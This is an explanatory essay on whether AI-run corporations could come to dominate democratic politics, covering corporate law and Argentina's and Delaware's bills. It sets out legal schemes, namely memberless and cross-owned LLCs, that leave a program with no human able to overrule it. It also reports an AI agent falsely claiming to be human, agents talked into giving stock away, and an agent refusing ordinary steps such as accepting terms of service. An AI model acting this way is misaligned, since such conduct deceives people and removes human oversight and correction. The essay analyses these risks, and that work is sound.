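# Could AI-run corporations come to dominate democratic politics?

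## What an algorithmic corporation is and why some fear its political power

An algorithmic corporation, also called an automated firm or AI-run firm, is a company in which AI systems make most of the ordinary and strategic decisions, whoever owns it. Ordinary decisions include prices, stock and staff rotas, while strategic ones include which markets to enter, whom to sue and which laws to lobby against. In 2026, Argentina's government and officials in the US state of Delaware each proposed a legal form for companies run by AI systems. The proposals added urgency to an older worry that such companies could gather wealth, use the political rights that companies already have, and leave human voters with little say.

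### Companies as legal persons

Only a "person" can sign a contract or bring a lawsuit, and the law recognises two kinds. Human beings are natural persons. Corporations, nonprofit organisations and limited liability companies are artificial persons, which people create under government rules. Gervais and Nay (2023), in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, describe artificial persons as tools people use to pool their assets and limit what they owe to outsiders. The idea is traditionally traced to a 1250 commentary on church law in which Pope Innocent IV treated monasteries as fictional persons. Because monasteries had no soul, their rights differed in kind from those of human beings, as Hoel and Aguirre (2026) recount in *The Rights Monster*.

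Suppose ten people put $10,000 each into a bakery and incorporate it. The company itself owns the ovens, signs the lease and gets sued if a customer has a claim. The ten investors are shareholders, each owning a tenth of the company. They elect directors, who set the strategy and appoint the executives who run the business day to day. If the bakery fails owing $300,000, its creditors can take whatever the company still has but not the shareholders' houses, so each investor loses at most $10,000. This rule, called limited liability, makes people willing to back a business they do not manage, but it leaves part of the loss with lenders, customers and anyone the business has injured.

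That last effect is why limited liability matters so much for AI. In an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks who then pays for harm. Zucca lists three features that set AI entities apart from ordinary firms. One is that they cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many companies that each hold very little money. Another is that many of them may run on the same underlying model, so that one defect causes harm across all of them at once.

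A limited liability company, or LLC, is a looser form than a corporation. Its owners, called members, decide who runs the business in a private operating agreement, and they do not need a board. This matters for software because Delaware's corporation statute requires directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*. According to Gervais and Nay, the LLC laws of several US states do not require humans to oversee a company's operations.

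In law, an AI system is property, not a person, and it can neither own anything nor bind anyone to a contract. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) explains how an AI system can get around this by controlling a company. The company has the rights, and whoever controls it decides how to use them, so a program in control can in effect exercise rights to own property, hire lawyers, speak freely and spend money on political campaigns.

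### Who owns and who decides

Ownership and control are separate questions, and the answers give four cases that writers on the subject often run together.

The US delivery company DoorDash uses AI, but it is not an algorithmic corporation because humans still choose its strategy. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, reports that DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million non-employee drivers, about 340 for each employee. On platforms of this kind, algorithms in the app, rather than human managers, hire, evaluate, pay and dismiss drivers.

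Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is an AI-managed firm with human owners. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the startup Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and told it to run a retail business. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, chose the logo, the interior and the goods, and hired the staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), humans signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon Labs formally employs the workers and steps in when needed. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months, and that Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop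 with no staff and forced it to close. The shop shows that this arrangement is possible, but not yet that it can be profitable.

Two legal forms now under discussion would make the same arrangement official. In the A-corp, proposed by Arbel and colleagues, identified humans would own the company and AIs would run it. In Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company, a single member would supply the capital and an AI agent would manage the business. That member may itself be a company, as Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains, so there could be one or more companies between the AI-run business and its nearest human owner.

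In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, holders of digital tokens vote on proposals, and code on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common) carries out the results. Wyoming created a legal form for these organizations, the DAO LLC, and its legislature later debated how to keep meaningful human control over the "algorithmically managed" kind. A DAO whose human members do the voting is a sort of cooperative. It becomes an algorithmic corporation only if AI systems cast most of the votes or settle most matters without a vote. Outsiders may find it hard to tell when that has happened. MIT's *Human Control of Algorithmic Entities* raises the question of how an authority with the power to dissolve an LLC would learn that no human remained in charge.

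The remaining case has neither human owners nor human managers. LoPucki calls it an algorithmic entity and requires that the algorithm make the decisions without human participation and that the person who wrote it no longer be able to modify it. The usual example is a hypothetical from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, in which software runs a network of Bitcoin vending machines. It pays people to install and refill the machines, checks that they have done the work, and uses the takings to keep running. Argentina's bill comes close to this case by making human shareholders optional, but The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that a human would still answer for the company's debts.

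Different fears about automated firms apply to different cases. The fear that nobody will be left to punish applies mainly to the algorithmic entity and to a DAO whose members have stopped taking part. The fear that automated firms will outgrow their rivals applies to any company that has replaced its human managers, which includes Andon Market's successors as well as the algorithmic entity. Fears about campaign money and cheap automated lobbying apply to all four cases, because a human-run company could automate its lobbying without replacing anyone on its board. The fear that governments will stop needing their citizens' work also applies to all four, because it depends on how much labour AI replaces across the whole economy and hardly at all on who manages any one firm.

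### Participation, influence and domination

Political participation is what people do to influence government, such as voting, standing for office, donating, petitioning, lobbying and protesting. Companies can lobby and, within limits that vary by country, spend money on politics, but they do not vote in public elections or sit in parliament. They can also sway a government without participating, because governments need their investment, jobs and taxes. Political scientists call this the structural power of business.

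Political domination is a much stronger condition, in which automated firms usually get their way on contested matters and human citizens cannot reverse this by lawful means. Suppose a delivery platform spends heavily against a bill on drivers' pay, and the bill fails. The platform has influenced the legislature, but this is not domination if voters can elect different members two years later who can pass the bill. Domination would mean that the platforms win most such fights, year after year, and that no election, lawsuit or protest changes the pattern. The definition is limited to contested matters because a firm getting what most citizens also want is not evidence that it has power over them.

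Whether citizens can reverse an outcome is not settled by the survival of elections.

Elections can survive in a country whose citizens can no longer reverse an outcome. Harari observes in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that dictators rarely abolish elections, preferring to keep them as a façade. He argues that a democracy corrects its mistakes through courts and free media as well as elections, and that a government that captures the courts and media can manipulate the vote. By the same reasoning, automated firms could dominate a country in which everyone still votes.

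The definition doesn't specify who benefits. If humans own the firms and the AI managers do what the owners want, domination by automated firms is rule by a small group of rich people who employ very capable managers. If the owners have lost control, or never existed, it is a new kind of rule. A citizen on the losing side might not notice much difference between the two, but the remedies differ because a state can tax or imprison a human owner.

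### How the worry developed

LoPucki's article is the starting point for most of the later discussion, though politics is not its main subject. It argues that algorithmic entities would do best in crime and terrorism, because they have no body to arrest, and it mentions campaign spending only in a list of rights. Its more political argument is that reform is unlikely, because governments compete to sell company charters and so have a reason to regulate lightly. Charters supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. LoPucki also speculated that algorithmic entities might themselves join the opposition to reform. An early reply, Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018), argued that existing corporations already show much of the behaviour LoPucki feared.

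Campaign money became central to these fears in 2024, when Harari published *Nexus*, a history of information networks. In a conversation about the book, recorded in Big Think's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he imagined someone incorporating an AI. The AI sells its services online, invests the earnings and becomes perhaps the richest person in the United States. It then gives billions to a candidate in exchange for more rights for AIs. The scenario adds this exchange to LoPucki's list of rights, since an AI could use its money to gain new rights that make it easier to gain more money. Harari did not estimate how likely this was. In the months before that year's US election, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation* discussed whether corporations' growing reliance on AI threatened the legitimacy of democracy, a concern that applies even to firms with entirely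 human boards.

In March 2026 Davis, a professor of business and sociology at the University of Michigan, used "algorithmic corporation" to mean a company with no people in it that pursues a core mission, which outsiders may or may not be able to see. Davis adapted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paper clips, replacing the paper clips with shareholder value. This definition is narrower than the one given at the start and excludes Andon Market, which has three human employees, although an AI makes nearly all its decisions. Davis worried mostly about wages and prices set individually for each person, and thought governments had the tools to prevent the worst, including company laws that bar non-human entities from being proprietors.

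The debate then moved from essays to bills. Harari responded to Argentina's plan in a newspaper article, translated in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, warning that companies without humans could donate to campaigns and might end up governing people. President Javier Milei disputed the warning. Delaware's legislators are due to consider their own proposal in January 2027, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. In November 2026, Hoel and Aguirre argued that almost any rights for AI, including machine-only corporations, put society on a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. They could be right about where a series of small legal changes leads even if each change looks harmless when legislators adopt it.

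### The argument in five steps

Taken together, these writings suggest an argument with five steps.

1. Software can control a company. The law either permits this already or soon will, and any human whose signature the law still requires does not really decide.
2. Such companies outgrow human-run ones. They work faster or more cheaply, reinvest what they earn, and come to hold a large share of the economy's wealth.
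3. Companies hold political rights. In the United States these include a right to spend on election campaigns, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United* (2010).
4. Wealth and automation turn those rights into outcomes. Money, lobbying and persuasion on a large scale change what legislators and officials do, and do not merely add to the noise around them.
5. Voters lose the means to reverse this. Elections and courts stop correcting the results, perhaps because the state no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes.

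The last step draws mainly on the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, in which humans lose influence without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

Political domination by this route needs every step. If automated firms are legal but unprofitable, they have little to spend. If they are rich but money buys few votes in the legislature, their wealth gives them little political power. And if they win for a decade but voters then throw out their allies and rewrite company law, they lose the great influence they had. The conclusion is also less likely than it feels to a reader who finds each step plausible. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). At 90 percent a step, the figure is 59 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and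 each step's chance has to assume the earlier ones hold because the steps are not independent. AI good enough to beat human managers would probably also be good at lobbying, and Harari's imagined donor uses success at the fourth step to widen the rights in the third.

Weaker conclusions don't depend on every step of the argument. Software control of companies, combined with limited liability, is enough to leave injured people with nobody who can pay them, even if automated firms never grow large. The first two steps alone would put machines in charge of a great deal of wealth. Corporations need only the third and fourth steps to gain more influence over legislation, and DoorDash or any other human-run firm could do this with AI tools. Voters could even lose control of government while every company in the country kept a human board, if those boards replaced enough workers with AI. A law requiring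 human directors everywhere would therefore block the full argument at its first step but would not prevent voters from losing control in this way.

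## How the law lets software control a company

A company can bind itself to follow a computer program, even though the law gives the program no standing of its own. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of US common law, a program is only an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot act as anyone's agent. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2017) describes a way around this rule that uses an LLC's operating agreement. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first proposed the method in 2014, and lawyers still disagree about whether it would work.

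### Binding a company to a program

An operating agreement can make a payment or a decision depend on almost anything that a court could later verify. Bayern observes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that business owners may already take their pay under formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail, and the agreement still makes the result binding. It can even commit the company to do whatever a particular program decides. Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, call this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle, which holds that a company's governing agreement can adopt the output of any physical system as the company's own act. The only requirement is that a court can establish what the program decided, so a simple program that brokers online storage would qualify as well as an advanced AI.

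Such a clause does not by itself give the program lasting control, because the members can amend the agreement. A sole member could overrule the program or take the profits. Bayern proposes removing the member. The founder sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an agreement that the company will act as the program determines. The founder then transfers to the company the machines the program runs on and any rights in its code, and withdraws. This leaves a zero-member LLC, which has an agreement, assets and a program but nobody inside it who could change the arrangement.

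Statutes normally limit how long an LLC can exist without a member. More than twenty US states base their LLC law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern reads the 90 days as a default that the operating agreement can replace, so the founder could set a much longer limit or none. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period set in the agreement.

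### What the company gains

The vending-machine business in Bayern's hypothetical could then own its machines, rent space for them, sue a supplier and defend itself in court. It could also hold shares in other companies or enter a partnership. LoPucki notes Bayern's further point that a program in control of one company could set up more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

Bayern, unlike LoPucki, limits his claim to these private-law capacities and treats constitutional rights, such as free speech, as a separate question that he does not settle. Showing that a business can sign a lease does not show that it can make political donations, so the method alone does not establish the third step of the feared process.

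Regulators can still fine the company, creditors can sue it and the state can seek to dissolve it. If it failed to answer a lawsuit, it would lose by default, so the program would have to detect when the company needed a lawyer and hire one, or the founder could retain one in advance with authority only to defend claims. Inside the company, though, no member can sell the business, replace the program or withdraw the money.

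### Companies whose members have no power

One option for a founder who doubts that a court would accept a memberless company is cross-ownership. The founder creates two LLCs, each with an agreement that hands its decisions to the program, then makes each a member of the other and leaves both. Each company now has one member, so the time limit for memberless companies never starts, but neither has a human member. Corporation statutes generally bar a subsidiary from voting shares it holds in its parent, to prevent boards from entrenching themselves this way, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

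The founder can also keep human members but make it almost impossible for them to act. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) describes a hypothetical LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers scattered over a wide area, who are each paid a small sum to join. Any new business decision or change to the agreement requires 990 votes, and 20 members have been paid extra to always vote no. At most 980 can vote yes, so the program stays in control. A more practical version needs only four people who support the project and agree that only a unanimous vote can overrule the program. A member of a deadlocked LLC can ask a court to dissolve it, but courts seldom agree, and the founder can have members promise in advance not to ask.

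These variants have a stronger legal basis than the zero-member LLC. LoPucki doubted that New York's statute or the uniform act lets an LLC remain without members, but thought the cross-owned pair would probably satisfy the law of all or nearly all US states.

### Whether courts would accept the scheme

Matthew Scherer answered Bayern in a series of online essays and then in a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal*. Bayern describes the main legal objection as one about definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Scherer also pointed to the statutes' many references to members and managers, and to the pronouns "him or her", as signs that legislators expected human beings to be in charge. More broadly, he predicted that judges would find the result absurd and refuse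 to honour it, whatever the wording seemed to allow.

Bayern replied by citing other parts of the same statutes. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section sets out conditions in which an LLC continues without members. Virginia lets founders create an LLC that has no members yet and sets no default limit on how long it may stay that way. Lawyers use such provisions to form shelf companies, which they keep until someone needs one. The pronouns are weak evidence, because one company has been able to manage another in New York for decades. Even a successful challenge might not end the program's control quickly, since a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs. That can take years, and Bayern argues that an algorithm could do it.

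Bayern has the stronger argument on the statute's wording. Shelf companies, which are formed before they have members, refute the claim that a company without members is inconceivable under US law. They are weaker evidence that the law would allow a company to remain without members permanently, because a shelf company is meant to acquire members and Bayern's has deliberately got rid of them. A judge who cared about the statute's purpose could accept a shelf company and still reject Bayern's.

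Bayern answers the charge of absurdity by arguing that judges would face the question only in specific cases. Suppose an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours learn about the robot eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is hard to see what they have lost or what claim they could bring. If a court dissolved the company, it would have to decide whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. The example favours Bayern, though, because nobody has been harmed. A court would have a stronger reason to look past the company's legal form if the company had injured people and had no money to pay them, or if a state official brought the case.

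Bayern needs only one state to accept the scheme. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its members and management. A founder could therefore form the company in the most permissive state and do business in the others. This is one reason competition between states for company registrations matters to the dispute.

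German lawyers debated whether a company can exist without members long before anyone proposed putting software in charge of one. A German limited company, or GmbH, can lose its only member by accident, for instance when it inherits its own shares. Max Hachenburg argued in 1915 that such a company could continue indefinitely. According to Bayern and colleagues, most German scholars now hold that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves, partly because a company without members has no working body to make its decisions. That objection is much weaker if software can make those decisions.

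### Corporations and their directors

The law gives software less room to control a corporation than an LLC, at least on paper. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, and the Model Business Corporation Act, which more than half of US states have adopted, has a similar rule. Bayern concluded that a fully autonomous corporation was impossible. LoPucki disagreed, because Delaware's statute also lets a corporation's founding document provide for management by something other than a board, and a corporation without a board has no directors who need to be human.

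LoPucki tested this in 2016 by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document declared that it would have no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, would manage it. Delaware granted the charter and later accepted an annual tax report that named no director. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing. The test did not involve an AI, and a filing office's acceptance carries less legal weight than a court ruling.

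A human board may still leave a company's decisions to an AI. Directors who approved whatever the AI recommended would satisfy the rule that directors must be natural persons, although they might breach their duty to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests. An owner who can dismiss directors at will can usually find compliant ones. Some firms supply nominee directors, who act on a client's instructions, for a fee, and LoPucki cites reporting that two such people each held more than 4,000 directorships.

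LoPucki also examined company law in eight jurisdictions outside the United States: the Cayman Islands, China, Germany, India, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and a free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. None permits a company without members, but all eight let one company be a member of another. Five require a human to act for the controlling company. That person seemed to have much independent authority only in Switzerland and China. In the other three, the rule mainly gave officials someone to hold responsible, and an algorithm could in principle hire and instruct such a person.

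An ownerless AI would have much more difficulty secretly controlling a company that sells shares to the public. Investors expect well-known business people on the board, and US law requires anyone who owns or controls more than 5 percent of the shares to disclose it. LoPucki concluded that an algorithmic entity would have to commit securities fraud to hide its nature while controlling a public company. An AI that openly manages a public company for human shareholders does not face that problem.

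### Statutes for decentralized organizations

A few US states provide for management by software in their company law. Vermont authorised an LLC that may use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance. Wyoming created its DAO LLC in 2021, and Tennessee followed with a similar form in 2022. Both states let founders choose whether members or code will manage the company. Tennessee's name for the code option refers to smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and carry out agreed terms automatically.

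These statutes make part of Bayern's method unnecessary, because a founder no longer has to argue that code may manage a company. But they still require members. Wyoming's statute requires a DAO to have at least one, and as passed in 2021 it allowed algorithmic management only if the underlying code could still be updated. It also provided for a DAO to dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year. If humans control the updates, the DAO falls outside LoPucki's definition of an algorithmic entity. But the upgrade rule alone would not prevent an AI system that held most of the voting tokens from controlling the updates.

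### What governments know about who is in control

LoPucki argued that governments cannot tell which companies have non-human controllers because they don't know who controls companies in general. A Delaware corporation has to name the person who files its papers, an agent who can receive legal documents and a contact for that agent. None of these people needs to know who ultimately owns the company. They may all be professionals who do the same job for thousands of clients.

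Experiments suggest that the firms that set up companies are not much better informed. A team led by the political scientist J. C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous incorporation to 3,773 of these firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier trial, Sharman approached 54 firms. Seventeen were willing to form a company without independent proof of identity, but only two of those would also supply an anonymous bank account. Under such conditions, an AI-run company could form easily but still have trouble using the ordinary financial system.

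When LoPucki wrote, Congress had spent nine years considering a bill to make companies identify the people behind them. It later passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in 2021 and required most small companies to report their owners and controllers to the Treasury, with reporting starting in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there must still report. LoPucki's description therefore holds again at the federal level for most US companies.

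Even the full reporting rule would have revealed less about AI than this history suggests, because it required companies to name the humans who own or control them. A company with no such humans would have had to admit this or name someone falsely, and LoPucki thought investigators could often expose a false name because front men tend to confess when the police confront them. But an owner who had handed every decision to an AI could have filed a truthful report without mentioning the AI. Ownership registers can therefore help officials find an algorithmic entity, but not the much larger class of automated firms that have ordinary owners. Officials can still investigate a particular company, question its staff and demand its records, so LoPucki's claim is too strong if it means they can never find out who or what controls a company. But the United States has no routine way to find this out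 across millions of companies.

### Argentina's companies bill

Argentina's government proposed to recognise AI-run companies explicitly in law. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a general reform of company law that included two new legal forms, the automated company in Article 14 and the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) in Articles 258 to 265. The following month President Javier Milei described the plan in the *Financial Times* as a law for "non-human corporations". These companies could run without human employees, and AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments".

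The bill was less ambitious than the article. In July 2026 CNA reported that, according to corporate lawyers, an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results, and the company would be liable for damage its systems caused. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said that automated companies already existed in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. A supermarket without cashiers can still keep all its managers, so this idea is much more modest than Milei's.

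Accounts conflict on how much human involvement the original text required. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* describes the automated company as one that can pursue its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. That definition does not specify who must run the company. According to the same article, computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the version sent to the Senate even allowed boards made up of AI agents, which contradicts the lawyers' reading in CNA's report.

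The rules for DAOs are clearer. Article 260 requires a DAO's administrators to be human and their appointment to appear in the public register. Other provisions require the code to admit only token holders with verified identities, and a DAO would dissolve if a change to its code defeated those checks. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of the group Bitcoin Argentina, told CNA that an industry built around anonymity would find this hard to accept. The president's office replied that anonymous DAOs could continue to operate outside the new law but would not receive its benefits.

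The Senate's handling of the bill suggests that the wording on automated companies did leave a gap. The committee resumed its debate on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026), and later that month the government decided to amend the bill after criticism. The main change concerned automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the new text would require identifiable humans to take responsibility for them, iProfesional reports. The government would have had little reason to centre the amendments on this requirement if the original bill had plainly included it. Specialists who appeared before the committee remained divided, La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported on 19 August.

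The promised change did not satisfy the critics. In September more than thirty civil society organisations wrote to Bullrich asking the Senate to delete Article 14 and the whole DAO section. According to Infobae, they argued that the bill would allow algorithms to operate companies with only a nominal legal representative and no documented human supervision. They also wanted Article 102 to require a human to authorise in advance, and in writing, any significant action a company takes through AI. Their letter noted that Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the reform, had called it an "experiment" and acknowledged that national company law contained nothing comparable. The Argentine Industrial Union, the country's main manufacturers' association, had already asked the government to withdraw both new forms.

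The proposed Article 102 goes further than the requirement for a human administrator by requiring a human to approve each significant action. An administrator who answers for the company but never examines its decisions could be little more than one of LoPucki's nominees. Requiring approval creates a record of who approved each action, but it cannot guarantee that the person understood the decision or felt free to refuse. It would also slow the company down, which defeats part of the purpose of automating it.

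The bill has not become law. In their September letter, the organisations asked for a public hearing before the committee issued its report, and iProfesional describes the reform as under discussion in the Senate and open to further changes. A separate proposal in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, whose title refers to human responsibility, also covers automated companies and DAOs.

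### Companies with no owner

No law makes an AI system a legal person in its own right, and some US states explicitly rule this out. No country has yet created a legal category for companies run by AI. Several legal experts told CNA that Argentina would be the first to do so.

Nobody has publicly identified an ownerless company run by AI. BA 230 Corporation had a law professor behind it, and Andon Market has human owners who can step in. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exists, because operating agreements are private and a founder could conceal the arrangement. But a founder has to give the business away, which few investors would want to do. LoPucki listed some people who might: donors who do not trust a charity's future managers to follow their wishes, wrongdoers who want to distance themselves from a crime, and curious programmers. Someone who wants to make money can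 get the same automation by keeping the shares and letting an AI run the company. Automated firms with human owners are therefore the most likely to attract large investments.

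## Whether AI-run firms could outcompete human-run ones

Investors will put large sums into automated firms only if AI managers make money, but in public trials they have mostly lost money. Andon Labs, the startup behind Andon Market, ran most of these trials to find out how AI managers fail, which its founders care about more than retail margins, according to Observer. The results are therefore better evidence of the mistakes AI managers make than of the most they could earn.

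### Vending machines, a shop and a café

The series began with Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts. A second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new agent roles were all introduced at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later bankrupted another of the machines by persuading it to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

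Andon Labs had seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon's staff to do physical jobs such as restocking.

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna, is a harder test because it pays rent and employs people. It lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. In September 2026 an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. Revenue was far below the cost of the AI itself. The remaining $60,000 implies a loss of $40,000, which is hard to reconcile with the $62,000 loss that Entrepreneur had reported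 after four months. One of the reports may have confused the money left with the money lost.

Luna also depends on people for more than physical work. Andon's team handles employment matters, including a worker's pay when Luna cancels a shift. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the policy it wrote and someone had to remind it. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI keeps a checklist. Luna has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked Carson to pick it up. Carson still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility over time off.

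Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority to operate it, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In these businesses, a lead agent generally acts as chief executive while sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026). When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. The café was busy but lost money. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that it lost $6,000 while Google's Gemini ran it, before a GPT model took over.

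### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In the newest trial, AI systems chose their own lines of business, and all fifteen of their companies lost money. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave three leading models $1,000 for each of five online companies per model, along with bank accounts, debit cards, email, web hosting and the ability to create sub-agents. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the companies could not send unsolicited sales messages, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

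| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away a Santa actor who was available within the 24 hours. Fable found customers for funeral programmes and for energy reports that builders need for permits, but spent too much on advertising. Its funeral business made two sales but lost $503, the largest loss among the fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

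Together the companies lost $2,742, or about 18 percent of their starting money, not counting the cost of running the models. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also reports that Astra asked for it 21 times and that Fable and Astra passed some tasks to a human. The companies therefore lost money even though they were not completely automated.

Three days is too short to judge a business, though. Most human founders would also have spent more on advertising than they earned by then, and Andon Labs did not run human-led companies for comparison. The share of advertising clicks that led to a purchase is a more useful measure. Fable's rate was 1.7 percent, while human-run sites typically reach about 4 percent. At 4 percent, Fable would have made about 26 sales instead of 11. At the same average price, the extra revenue would have been about $940, nearly enough to cover the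 $1,013 that its five companies lost. The calculation leaves out the cost of serving the extra customers, but it supports Andon Labs' conclusion that the models are getting close to running a profitable business alone, though they cannot do so yet.

Planning a company seems to be easier for these models than finding customers. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Fable did a great deal of competent work from one instruction, but that work has not yet produced revenue.

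### A simulated year and a real office

AI managers do much better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. In a September 2026 ranking, GPT-6 Astra finished first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182. The best score had risen by an average of about $822 a month.

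Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would end the year with roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model reached about a quarter of that. If the trend stayed on a straight line, closing the gap would take almost five more years, but AI progress often comes in jumps, and the human figure doesn't come from people playing the game. It is also unclear how far success in the simulation carries over to real shops. ZenML notes that models may behave differently when they recognise a simulation, and Andon Labs has started building simulated copies of its real businesses to get around this.

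Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on the kind of office work a company needs every day. Its researchers took tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by the standard they expect from a colleague. In October's round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

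In November the newer Fable 5.2 scored about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. An AI manager with that last habit could lose money by hiring the wrong people and keeping the wrong suppliers. The tasks come from a single research organisation, so a company selling insurance or shoes might get different results.

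### Why automated firms might grow faster

AI-run firms could still grow fast despite poor results today, because the argument for this depends on advantages that human managers can never match. The most obvious is a smaller payroll. Suppose a company has sales of $1 million and costs of $950,000, including $200,000 for managers and office staff. If AI does their work for $50,000, profit rises from $50,000 to $200,000. The AI has to be cheap and good enough for this to work, and so far Andon Market's is neither. The shop still pays its clerks, and its AI costs more than the shop takes in from sales.

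In the long run, being able to copy a good manager may matter more to an AI-run firm's success than saving on wages. A retail chain with one successful AI manager could run the same model, instructions and notes in a hundred branches by the next morning, whereas a chain with one brilliant human manager has to train or recruit a hundred others. But mistakes would spread just as quickly. A customer who talked one branch into a discount could try the same words in all the others.

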